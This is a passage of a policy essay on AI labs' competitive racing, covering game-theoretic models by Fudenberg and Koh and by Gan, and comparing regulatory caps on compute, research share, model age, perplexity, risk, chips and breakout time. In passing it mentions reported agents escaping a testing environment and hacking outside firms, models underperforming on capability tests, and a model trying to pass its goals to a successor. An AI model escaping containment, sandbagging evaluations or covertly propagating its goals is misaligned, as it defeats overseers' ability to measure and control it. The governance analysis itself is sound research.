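The upper bound holds only if each firm sees immediately that the other has stopped. Fudenberg and Koh then add a random detection delay that averages 1/ω, where ω is the speed of detection. During this delay, the firm that stopped falls behind a rival that is still advancing, and the hazard continues.

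They work this out for profits of the form e^(αt₁ − βt₂) and a constant hazard λ larger than α. Here α is how fast a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β is how fast its rival's progress lowers it. With discount rate r, both firms racing forever is an equilibrium whenever detection is slower than

ω̄ = rα / (λ − α + β).

In the paper's example, r = 0.1, λ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, which gives ω̄ = 1/15. One unit of time is the average wait for a disaster while the race lasts. News that one firm has stopped could take almost fifteen times that long, on average, to reach its rival, and stopping first would still be worthwhile. In units of current profit, a safe future is worth 10 and an endless race only 1.18, so even a small chance that the news arrives in time justifies stopping. When the detection rate exceeds ω̄, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium of this example.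 Each would still prefer the other to stop first, but when detection is fast the resulting delay is short, at most on the order of the detection lag.

This monitoring requirement is surprisingly weak, but it depends on each firm being certain that the other will stop once it learns the news.

Fudenberg and Koh relax that assumption by adding a "crazy" type of firm that never stops, whatever it sees. Such a firm need not be mad. A lab whose managers thought the hazard was zero would act in the same way. Trust is measured by ℓ, the odds a firm gives that its rival is rational, and it falls into three zones:

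- With low trust, no firm stops in any equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With medium trust, rational firms may all stop at once or may never stop. Both are equilibria, because a firm will stop together with its rival but will not go first.
- With high trust, going first can pay. The chance that two rational firms race forever is at most (ℓ̄/ℓ)², where ℓ̄ is the level at which high trust begins, so doubling the odds from there reduces this upper limit to a quarter.

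Faster detection moves the boundaries between these zones and can make outcomes worse before it improves them. The table shows the paper's example of a firm that puts the odds that its rival is rational at 0.09, or about an 8 percent chance. The payoffs follow from the paper's formulas and are in units of current profit. In the columns for stopping on an agreed date and for holding out, a rational rival stops on the agreed date. In the other two columns, it keeps going until it learns that the firm has stopped.

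| Average detection lag | Stop on an agreed date | Hold out until the rival has stopped | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 | 1.18 |

With a lag of 4, a firm that holds out leaves both firms exposed to the hazard for a long time, so it prefers to stop on the agreed date. With a lag of 1, holding out prolongs that exposure less, and it protects the firm from being left behind by a rival that never stops. Both firms therefore hold out, and the agreement collapses. Stopping first doesn't help either, since 1.07 is less than 1.18. With a lag of 0.25, a rational rival would follow so quickly that stopping first is better than racing, even with this little trust. As detection gets faster in this example, the joint stop fails once the average lag falls below about 2.3, and stopping first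 becomes worthwhile only below about 0.56.

In this example, the harmful range exists only if a firm thinks its rival has between about a 7 and a 12 percent chance of being rational. With more trust, faster detection destroys the joint stop only when it already makes stopping first worthwhile. Below about 5 percent, no speed of detection helps, and at 9 percent, even instant detection leaves up to a 30 percent chance that two rational firms race forever. For labs that distrust each other this deeply, raising trust would do more than faster monitoring. The example still shows a weakness in agreements with a common stopping date, because a lab may lose little by waiting to see whether the others stop.

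Stopping looks more attractive here than it would be in practice because the analysis assumes that the hazard ends when development ends and that no firm can restart. If existing models stay dangerous, a firm stops only when the proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ′ is the rate at which the hazard is rising. A severe but steady hazard then does not stop the race, and adding the same amount to the hazard at every level prolongs it, because firms have less future profit to protect. If firms can restart, the upper bound no longer applies, and the threat to resume could sustain either a longer race or an earlier stop.

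### Racing or pacing

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each change speed at any time, anywhere from zero (a pause) to one (racing), so a paused firm can restart. A safety threshold, which represents alignment research and the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between zero and one. There is no hazard while the more capable firm stays at or below the threshold. Above it, the hazard is positive and may grow with the distance. Existing AI models stay dangerous, even during a pause, until the threshold catches up. Pacing means advancing together along the threshold at speed g.

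The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant hazard that would make a race from the threshold worth as much as it is under the actual hazard, which may rise. The right-hand column uses α = 2, β = 1 and g = 1/2, values from one of the paper's illustrations.

| Region | Effective hazard | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is an equilibrium, lasting joint pacing is not | Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 |
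| Racing and pacing are both equilibria | Between the cutoffs | 0.5 to 1 |
| Pacing is an equilibrium, universal racing is not | Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 |

These regions apply when each firm's speed depends only on where the two firms and the threshold currently stand.

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth each firm gets when both race. Each advances faster by 1 − g, which adds α(1 − g) to its own profit growth, while its rival's equal advance subtracts β(1 − g), so the cutoff is (α − β)(1 − g). If the hazard is below this cutoff, both firms earn more from racing than from pacing, even after accounting for the danger. Better information about each other would not slow them down, because both prefer to race.

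Above the upper cutoff, a leader at the threshold does better by staying there for a while, even if its rival will race forever. It gives up some of its lead but avoids the hazard until the rival catches up.

Between the cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader starts on the threshold and the follower slightly behind. If the leader paces until the follower catches up and both then pace, the danger never arises. If the follower will keep racing regardless, pacing for a while earns the leader 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, and racing immediately earns it 0.3448. That difference of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race.

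In this middle region, each firm can also keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever if the other ever stops. This threat is credible, unlike a government's threat of a ruinous fine, because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

Faster safety progress, a higher hazard and greater patience all favour pacing. If safety advanced at 0.9 of top speed, the cutoffs in the example would fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2. Better safety research can therefore make an agreement easier to keep, besides its direct effect on risk. This may be a reason to fund it before anyone knows whether a pause is possible.

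The only loss from a disaster in the model is the firms' lost profit. The harm to everyone else could be far greater, so firms may race when the public would strongly prefer that they pace themselves.

### Hidden internal models

So far in this model, each firm can see its rival's true capability. Fudenberg and Koh also study a version in which an AI model stays hidden for a fixed lag L before it becomes public and earns money. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races forever.

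If the effective hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing fails however short the lag L is. If it is at or above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag. Between the two, pacing holds only while L stays below some maximum (provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff). An agreement that survives a given lag when both firms see great danger can therefore fail at the same lag when they see slightly less. For example, with a constant hazard, the example values and a discount rate of 3, the maximum lag is 0.09 for a hazard of 0.6, 0.27 for a hazard of 0.75, and 0.61 for a hazard of 0.9, or about 5, 20 and 55 percent of the average time to a disaster above the threshold.

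The model also assumes that an AI system poses no risk until the firm deploys it. But according to Axios, OpenAI's agents escaped a locked testing environment in July 2026 and hacked into at least two outside companies. If undeployed systems are dangerous, a lab that races secretly faces that danger before it earns anything, which should discourage it somewhat. A secret system can also do research, however. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, all firms have the same fixed top speed, so a hidden lead stops growing once the rival races too. If better systems also speed up research, as Gan assumes, the lead would keep growing. Nobody has combined these effects in one model, so the net result is uncertain.

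Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress. An outside evaluator working inside the lab, such as the testing organisation METR, could shorten or remove the lag. A limit that covers only released models would not change it.

### Gan's estimate of the effect of rivalry

Neither of these papers says how much faster real labs go because of rivalry. Gan attempts a number. Each of N labs chooses one share of its compute for capability research and keeps to it for the whole climb. Its payoff is

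e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B),

where H is the cumulative hazard from all labs, T is the lab's arrival date, Π is the prize, p is its chance of winning the prize, and B is what the lab is worth without it. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08. One month ahead of two level rivals, it wins with probability 35 percent instead of 33, and one year ahead with 55 percent.

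These small advantages have a large effect. If one of three labs arrives a month earlier, it gains 0.25 percent from discounting and 2.5 percent from better odds of the prize. It will therefore add up to 0.0275 to the cumulative hazard to save that month. When all three labs do the same, they add about 0.083. That is Gan's racing hurdle of 8.3 percent a month, meaning that racing labs accept another month of delay only if it lowers the industry's cumulative hazard by that much. In general, the hurdle is

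Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how strongly an early arrival improves the odds and π is the prize's share of the labs' total value. Without a prize for speed, only Nr remains, which is 0.75 percent a month. If the labs chose one share together to maximise their joint payoff, they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of just 0.25 percent.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of the climb | Chance of catastrophe |
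|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50 percent | 18 months | 75 percent |
| Two labs racing | 11 percent | 28 months | 53 percent |
| Four labs racing | 95 percent | 15 months | 81 percent |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 0.33 percent | 55 months | 12 percent |
| Common rule | 0.06 percent | 69 months | 6 percent |
| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7 percent | 30 months | 47 percent |

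The common rule sets the share that is best for the three labs jointly, without counting benefits to customers or harm to the public. A one-year delay removes a good part of the risk, but most of the reduction requires a much longer delay.

If a single lab cuts its research to 0.06 percent, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. That drop is only about 27 percent of what the common rule achieves. A voluntary promise by all three labs to follow the rule would not hold, because each would gain by speeding up again.

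Gan's most unexpected result is that research would slow to the pace of the common rule if every lab published all its capability findings immediately. No lab could get ahead, and any lab's research would move all of them closer to danger, so each would weigh the whole hazard against its own small gain from earlier arrival. In practice, labs would publish late and keep some work private, which would restore part of the reward for speed. Findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. The result is therefore a poor reason to publish everything and is best read as a measure of how much secrecy contributes to the race.

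#### How far to trust the numbers

Gan's model takes the 18 months as an input from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with the three companies and the chances of catastrophe with and without a cap on risk. All of these are the group's judgments. Gan then assumes that racing labs put half their compute into capability research and chooses κ so that the model reproduces that share. The model calculates the 69 months from the same inputs.

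His claim that the prize for speed explains most of the race also depends on the order in which he makes his changes and on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Removing the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing it after making each lab count the full hazard of its own research closes 39 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, those figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

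If the climb takes less than about 13 months, the fit fails because no value of κ makes racing labs choose a 50 percent share. Climbs this short are plausible, since Gan cites forecasts from the AI Futures Project's model whose medians for this stretch range from 9 to 18 months. In the short climbs he tests, keeping κ at its original value makes the race even faster, with labs putting 95 percent of their compute into capability research.

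The fit also fails if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8 percent. In surveys Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimates are 5 to 10 percent. The surveys ask a broader question than his, since they do not assume that labs advance at full speed, but anyone who puts the risk that low cannot use his calibration to attribute the race to the prize. In that range, labs would do at least as much research as he assumes simply because each ignores the danger to the others. The fit also fails if a year's pause would leave a risk above about 49 percent, or if more than about 79 percent of the hazard comes from having dangerous models in use rather than from training new ones.

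Gan's paper and both of Fudenberg and Koh's are working papers from the second half of 2026. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra and write the code, and says he checked all of its output. The ranking of his cases seems more reliable than the number of months or the percentages attached to them.

### When assurance is enough and when labs need force

Axios calls the labs' situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting even if it knows that the other will cooperate. Some lab leaders describe different preferences. Fudenberg and Koh recount that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would also pause. He replied, "I think so." Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that he would prefer that too. Taken at face value, these statements mean that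 both want to pause if the others do, and lack only the assurance that they will. But a lab that planned to defect would have good reason to say the same, so the statements are weak evidence of what either lab would do.

The models reach different conclusions because they make different assumptions about timing. Gan's labs choose one research share for the whole climb, so no lab can punish another for speeding up, and each gains by breaking a common rule. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms respond as soon as they see a change, which is enough to sustain pacing in the middle region. Real labs are somewhere in between. They are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's firms if they can discover a breach and react while most of the climb is still ahead, and closer to Gan's labs if the climb is fast and the best AI models are secret.

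If labs need only assurance that their rivals will slow down too, a limit requires a shared start date, a clear definition of slowing down, and early visibility into internal models. The threat that other labs will resume racing can serve as the penalty for breaking the limit.

If labs would race even when they were sure that everyone else had slowed, a limit has to be enforced, and how much enforcement it needs depends partly on monitoring. Suppose the hazard in the pacing example is 0.3, which is in the racing-only region. If the rival responds to a breach immediately, a penalty of about 8 percent of what the breaching firm would earn is enough to make pacing the better choice. If the rival never responds, the penalty has to be about 28 percent. Both figures assume that the firm is certain to pay the penalty.

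Labs may also need different treatment from one another. Suppose most would stop if the others did, but one would race regardless. Assurance alone would then fail for all of them, because each would have to allow for being left behind. If a government can stop that one lab and show the others that it has, it may not need to force the rest.

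## Choosing what to cap

If assurance alone won't slow the labs, a rule has to cap a quantity that an enforcer can measure. Labs will then use less of that quantity and more of whatever the rule leaves out. The link between the capped quantity and the danger also shifts as methods improve, so a strict cap can become loose within two years.

### Training compute

The compute thresholds in current law all count the operations that go into training a model.

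| Law | Threshold | Applies from | What a developer above it must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | 2 August 2025 | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2026 | Publish a report before release and report critical safety incidents; developers with revenue above $500 million also publish a safety framework |
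| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | 1 January 2027 | Broadly the same as in California |

Like the European threshold, the two American ones trigger duties and forbid nothing.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, want to turn such a threshold into a worldwide ceiling. They prefer counting operations to testing for dangerous capabilities because tests miss failures that nobody has thought of, and because a count lets a regulator act on a planned run before the model exists. They also mention limiting a cluster's speed, for example to 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running steadily at that speed would pass the European threshold in 28 hours and the American ones in less than twelve days.

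Frazier and Reddie (2025), in *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance*, object that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one. They would regulate how people use a model and examine the data behind it. That approach makes sense for a medical chatbot, but it does little to constrain a lab whose unreleased model is already doing AI research. Their other objection, that lawmakers may be stuck regulating compute while progress comes from better algorithms, is harder to answer.

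#### Erosion

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of compute buys. If it rises by a factor g every year, then a run of C operations t years from now does the work of

C · gᵗ

operations today. Researchers call this effective compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates g at about 3.5. The table adds a slower and a faster case.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Effective compute under a fixed cap after one year | After two years | Where a cap of 10²⁶ would have to stand after two years to stay as strict |
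|---|---|---|---|
| 3x | 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 3.5x | 3.5 times | 12 times | 8.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 6x | 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |

At the fastest rate, about 15 months from now a training run at the European threshold will match what a run of 10²⁶ operations achieves today. At the slowest rate, this will take 25 months.

A fixed threshold also covers more models as spending grows. By Epoch AI's estimates, the first model to use more than 10²⁶ operations was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These are probably undercounts, since they include only notable models. The threshold can therefore impose duties on many firms well behind the frontier while a more efficient and more dangerous model stays under it.

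The European Commission can revise its compute threshold through a delegated act, without repeating the full legislative process, whereas a California agency can only recommend changes to the legislature. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute than the previous best. But this only corrects for efficiency gains that a regulator has already seen in a model, and labs keep their best methods secret.

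GPT-5 illustrates a problem with using total training operations to measure AI progress. OpenAI has not published training compute figures for GPT-5 or GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 probably took less compute than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Yet GPT-5 was clearly more capable. OpenAI had put more of its effort into post-training, the stage in which a lab refines a model that has already learned from a large body of text. A regulator who tracked only total training operations would have mistaken GPT-5 for a less advanced model than GPT-4.5.

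Nothing suggests that OpenAI trained a smaller model to stay out of a law's reach, and there seems to be no documented case of a frontier lab shrinking a training run to avoid a threshold. Economists would test for avoidance by looking for bunching, an unusual number of models just below the threshold. There are too few frontier models for that test, and their developers mostly don't disclose how many operations they used in training. The absence of known cases is also weak evidence about how labs would respond to a future ceiling, because they have little reason to avoid testing and reporting duties but would have strong reason to avoid a ban.

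A lab under a hard ceiling on training runs could keep advancing in several ways, such as training a small model on the outputs of a larger one it already owns or spending more on experiments, which the ceiling doesn't cover. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang. Better methods accumulate while large runs are on hold, and progress comes in a burst once somebody approves one. Foreign rivals might steal the methods in the meantime. This is the best argument against relying on training compute alone, because the ceiling doesn't limit the research that makes it obsolete.

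### The share of compute that goes to capability research

Lifland's colleagues at the AI Futures Project would limit the research itself. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, November 2026) is the group's most detailed proposal. Labs would first disclose how they use their compute, with an independent auditor checking the figures, and then move compute out of capability research.

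The disclosure begins with a log of every job that runs on the lab's chips, including who started it, what kind of chip it used, for how many hours, and with which model and data. The lab converts the hours into a common unit, because an hour on a new chip is worth several on an old one. Then people and AI classifiers sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. That covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and any internal use of AI for these purposes. Work for customers counts too if the lab later trains on it. Larsen and Dean admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research, but they think the exact wording matters little as long as nobody can advance capabilities much with compute from another category.

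Their example shows a lab before and after the change.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research, including customer work that feeds into training | 66 percent | 20 percent |
| Serving customers | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Research with minimal effect on capabilities | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

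In the longer version of their proposal, posted on its own website, Dean and Larsen (2026) suggest that each lab make a disclosure every two weeks. It would include an estimate of its own error and short descriptions of perhaps 30 projects, drawn at random from those the lab classed as harmless. The lab would at first publish it under its SB 53 safety framework, and later in a form that carries real liability, such as its financial disclosures. Dean and Larsen expect labs to cheat without lying outright, for example by using compute outside the company or stretching the definition of harmless research. They hope extra auditing can hold the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a lab that reports 15 percent could be using 21 percent.

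They propose a stricter cap than the example, 15 percent from January 2027. They roughly estimate that it would delay the intelligence explosion (the rapid climb in capability once AI does most AI research) by a year, which they consider "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover. The year is meant to be used to put something more durable in place, such as the group's Plan A or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's international agreement, Plan S. They say they published quickly and are not very confident in any given detail.

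Gan's formula for the length of the climb gives a similar answer. Cutting the share of compute used for capability research from 66 to 15 percent lengthens the climb from 16.5 to 25.4 months, a delay of about nine months. Larsen and Dean's cap would also slow the period before the climb starts, which could account for the rest of the delay they estimate. The similarity between the two estimates is weak evidence, since Gan's 18-month baseline comes from Larsen and Dean's group.

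Giving up three quarters of its research compute delays a lab by less than a year because each step up in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, as ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* points out. A lab with a fifth of the compute is therefore some steps behind, rather than at a fifth of the level. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* found this pattern within two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, where multiplying training compute by a given factor multiplied the length of task that a model could complete by a roughly constant factor. ChinaTalk argues from this that a US slowdown need not forfeit the American lead, but it is also a reason to expect only modest delays from any cap on compute.

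#### A share or an amount

A cap on the share of compute that a lab spends on research still lets the amount grow with the lab's total compute. On Gan's assumptions, the lab that went from 66 to 15 percent would be back to its old amount of research compute after 13 months.

By Gan's formula, cutting capability research from 50 to 10 percent delays the full gain in capability by about ten months, but more than nine of those months come in the first half of that gain. The second half, where he thinks most of the danger lies, takes 3.7 months instead of 2.9. The AI Futures Project acknowledges the same weakness in its own compute proposals, which produce most of their delay at fairly low capability levels.

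The rule could instead fix research compute at the amount the lab used when the climb began. The lab would not have to cut anything on the first day, and it could still use all its new chips to serve customers. With the rest of Gan's assumptions unchanged, the climb would take 32 months, and its second half would take nearly eight. On these assumptions, a freeze delays the climb more than an 80 percent cut in research's share of compute does, and the delay comes later, when time is worth more.

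In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, the blogger felipecalerof proposes a hard cap on a lab's total research compute, a progressive tax below the cap, and a ceiling on single training runs as a backstop in case the lab evades the first two. He aims the cap at dangers that could arise suddenly, such as misaligned systems, and the tax at those that grow smoothly with capability. Small accounting errors also matter less under the tax, because they change the lab's bill slightly instead of deciding whether it has broken the law. But capping an absolute amount of compute requires a full inventory of the lab's chips and a breakdown of their use, and a lab that expects the freeze would have a strong incentive to expand its research beforehand.

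### Floors for customers and published safety research

In August, the AI Futures Project had offered a looser set of options that would start with a pause and move to subtler rules as auditors learned to enforce them.

The first of the subtler rules reserves at least 70 percent of a lab's compute for outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which leaves at most 5 percent for everything else. Instead of relying on classification, as the November proposal does, the rule would require labs to publish the code and results of their safety research. A lab that passed off capability research as safety research would therefore have to fund the work alone and share the benefit with every competitor.

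A lab that must publish everything will keep its production code out of its safety experiments, which makes them less informative about its real models. The group therefore wants some pre-approved exceptions, such as for code that would reveal a model's design, and would let labs appeal to an auditor in other cases. It would start with a floor of about 5 percent, low enough to do no harm even if labs spent all of it on capabilities, and raise it once the arrangement worked.

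Even then, it assumes that the safety work will leak into capability research and help it as much as another 5 percent of compute would. In Gan's formula, that leak shortens the climb from 33 months to 28. Many critics of safety research would predict a larger loss, but nobody has measured the leak.

A lab could get around the customer floor by selling computing time to an outside firm that uses it to produce training data, then buying the data back. The group would forbid labs from buying AI-generated data or training on customer activity. Larsen and Dean's later version, which counts such customer work against the research cap, seems easier for labs to accept, since they could keep learning from their users by giving up some of their research compute.

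### The models that a lab may use for research

Instead of adopting the floors, governments could restrict the AI systems that help with research, without limiting compute. Under the AI Futures Project's preferred version, labs could use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The group advises governments to choose either this restriction or the floors, though it would allow them to combine the restriction with the safety floor.

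How much the lag slows a lab depends on how quickly AI help is improving. If the research speedup from AI doubles every three months, a lab with nine-month-old models gets an eighth of the speedup it could have had. If the doubling takes 18 months, it still gets about 70 percent. The rule therefore slows fast, dangerous progress much more than gradual progress, and it does so late in the acceleration, when a cap on the compute share does little. It is also politically convenient, because people who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development should expect the rule to hold labs back very little. Labs would also probably release models to the public before using them internally, which gives everyone else some time to react.

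An auditor has to look inside the lab's daily work to see which model does each job and decide whether the job is AI research. Lifland adds that a lab could do the forbidden research with another company's publicly available model, or on compute that the auditor doesn't know about, so he thinks even this rule needs verified accounts of compute. When the age limit is counted from the end of training, a lab also gains by declaring a model finished sooner and leaving improvements to the next one.

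The rule can stay unchanged for years because the permitted models improve along with the frontier. For the same reason, it can only slow progress. To keep AI help with research below a certain level, the rule has to specify a fixed level of capability. The AI Futures Project also considers this option, but thinks a single country could feasibly adopt a fixed level only if that level were fairly high.

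### Capability and risk

A cap on capability targets what people fear more directly than a cap on compute, and better algorithms don't weaken it in the same way. However, capability is difficult to measure. The AI Futures Project suggests using a combined score such as Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, with some questions kept private so that labs cannot prepare for them. A lab might make its model underperform on the test, but the group thinks auditors could detect this by training the model on research tasks and checking whether hidden ability appears.

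OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different score. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* he argues for measuring how well a model predicts text before any post-training. Models read text in pieces called tokens. For a test text of N tokens that the model has never seen, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(token | all the tokens before it),

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower L means better prediction. On OpenAI's main test set, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. If the logarithm is natural, as in the formula, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37 to 40 percent. These look like small changes, but Pachocki associates them with large ones in what the models can do. Below 0.8, OpenAI saw what he calls transformative capabilities in cybersecurity and mathematics.

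He wants labs to agree on a first limit and on what they must achieve before they pass it. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, they might, for example, have to develop a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. He expects further capabilities between 0.7 and 0.68 and says OpenAI does not know what they will be. That makes the proposal more honest than most caps, because it makes no claim about where the danger starts, but it also makes any particular number hard to defend.

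Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* raises two technical problems. Labs train on different data and divide text into tokens differently, so their perplexity scores may not be comparable, and the measure may miss much of what a model gains in post-training. An auditor could probably solve the first problem by scoring every lab's models on the same private text and counting the loss per character instead of per token. The second problem is worse because a lab that reached the limit could stop there and put all its compute into post-training, which is roughly how GPT-5 overtook GPT-4.5 with less training compute. Still, a METR employee whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* has a point in calling perplexity a better basis for a limit than compute alone, given how much recent progress has come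 from efficiency. Mowshowitz considers it a good candidate for one measure among several.

The AI Futures Project regards all such quantities as proxies for risk, and would eventually cap risk directly, for example at 1 percent a month. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would each estimate the risk for the coming period, and the regulator would take a weighted average. A lab could then meet the limit in ways other than slowing down, such as choosing a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or withdrawing a model caught trying to pass its own goals to its successor. The group thinks this is the best rule if governments run it well, but warns that a cap on near-term risk may do little for long-term safety research, and that a hostile government could use a subjective assessment to punish a company it dislikes. A cap on compute shares is harder to abuse in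 this way because every company faces the same percentage.

### Chips held

Chips are the easiest of these quantities to find, and governments already count them in trade rules. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than a small cluster. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* puts the limit at the equivalent of about 760 Nvidia H100 chips.

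An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, and perhaps 40 percent of that in a long training run. A cluster of 760 H100s would therefore need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶. A chip cap limits how fast a lab can train, but not how much computation it can use in total if it keeps training. If efficiency triples each year, however, a run started on the same cluster two years from now could match today's ten-year run in a little over a year.

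The limit also has to cover rented chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so there would be plenty for them to rent. A lab at its cap can also move chips from serving customers to training. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* says that a lab whose total compute grows more slowly because of shortages can keep enlarging its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a bigger share. A legal cap on chips would likewise reduce the compute available to customers before it slowed the growth of training runs.

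In the longer run, a freeze on chips could matter a great deal, because new algorithms come from experiments, which need compute. In one rough run of the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, stopping all growth in experiment and training compute at the start of 2027 delayed full automation of coding from 2030 to 2039. Stopping growth at the start of 2029 delayed it only to March 2031, or by about a year. A freeze prevents future growth but leaves the existing stock of compute in place, so it achieves less when that stock is larger. The run used one forecaster's settings and an unreleased version of the model, so I would not base a treaty on the nine-year delay, but the sensitivity to the starting date seems believable.

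### The time needed to break out

None of these limits specifies how far a cheat could get before anyone stopped it. A proposal from September 2026 would instead set the limit by how long a cheat would need to reach dangerous capabilities. The idea comes from the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which aimed to keep the country at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. AI developers could build only systems that would still leave a skilled, well-funded team two to three years away from AI that can improve itself without human help or help people carry out attacks with biological weapons. The proposal sets the margin at two to three years because institutions would need at least one year to react, and the estimate may be badly wrong.

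Unlike progress in enriching uranium, progress in AI speeds up further progress. A country with half the enriched uranium it needs for a bomb still has half the work left, but in Gan's scenario a lab that has covered half of the climb needs only three more months. A limit that kept breakout time at one year would have to stop the climb in its sixth month, when labs have covered just 10 percent of it.

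Breakout time also shrinks even when every lab obeys the rule. If labs stopped at that point but kept doubling their compute every six months, after a year the same formula would give a breakout time of only seven months. The regulator would then have to limit chips as well or lower the permitted capability, and the proposal allows for both. If a leaked method let every lab do more with the same compute, the authority might order labs to destroy their newest models and return to the previous generation. The proposal even suggests that GPT-6 may already need to be destroyed. No lab has agreed to anything like that, and ordering a lab to destroy a product that earns billions would take far more political resolve than ordering it not to build the next one.

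Inspectors could estimate Iran's breakout time by weighing its uranium and counting its centrifuges. Nobody can measure an AI lab's breakout time that way, so the estimate would have to come from a forecasting model, and forecasters disagree by years. I think breakout time works better as a test of other limits than as a legal limit. For any cap on chips or research compute, a regulator can ask how long a cheating lab would need to break out, and tighten the cap if that is less time than it takes to catch the lab.

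| Quantity that the rule names | What someone must observe | How a lab would adapt | How the rule ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations in a training run | Chips and hours behind each model | More experiments and post-training; small models that learn from large ones | Admits 9 to 36 times the effective compute after two years |
| Share of compute in capability research | Every job, and what it is for | Reclassify research; use outside compute | Loosens as total compute grows |
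| Amount of compute in capability research | The same, plus a full inventory of chips | Enlarge research before the start date; hide chips | Loosens only with efficiency, which it also slows |
| Floors for customers and published safety research | That customers are real and results are public | Buy back data from customers; publish late | Loosens as total compute grows |
| Age of the models used for research | Which model does which job | Finish models early; use other firms' models | Moves with the frontier |
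| Capability score or perplexity | Test results for internal models | Underperform on tests; improve what the score misses | Holds until the test loses its meaning |
| Assessed risk | Everything that bears on danger inside the lab | Press the assessors; adopt real safeguards | Assessors update it continually |
| Chips held | Deliveries, data centres and rentals | Rent elsewhere; take chips from customers | Loosens with efficiency; a count of chips also loosens as chips improve |
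| Breakout time | Capability, chips and the speed of research together | Dispute the forecast; advance in secret | Needs constant tightening |

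## Setting the level, the length and the exit

Once drafters have chosen what to cap, they still have to decide how strict the cap will be, how long it will last and how it will end. A strict cap may require more safety research than anyone can finish in time, and a loose one may barely reduce the danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan works through a scenario in which the same ceiling has both faults.

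### A ceiling and a deadline together

A government that slows its labs down would like to promise both a safety ceiling and a deadline. The ceiling in this case is a combined hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies. The deadline is that no level of capability arrives more than 12 months later than it would have at full speed. The 12 months represent the time a rival country would need to catch up.

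Whether the government can keep both depends on how dangerous the final model is and how quickly safety research can make it less so. Gan writes the hazard as

λ = (h + k·v) · e^(−S),

where h is the monthly danger of having a model of a given capability in the world, k is the danger of each further step in capability, v is the speed of progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each time S grows by ln 2, or about 0.69, the hazard halves.

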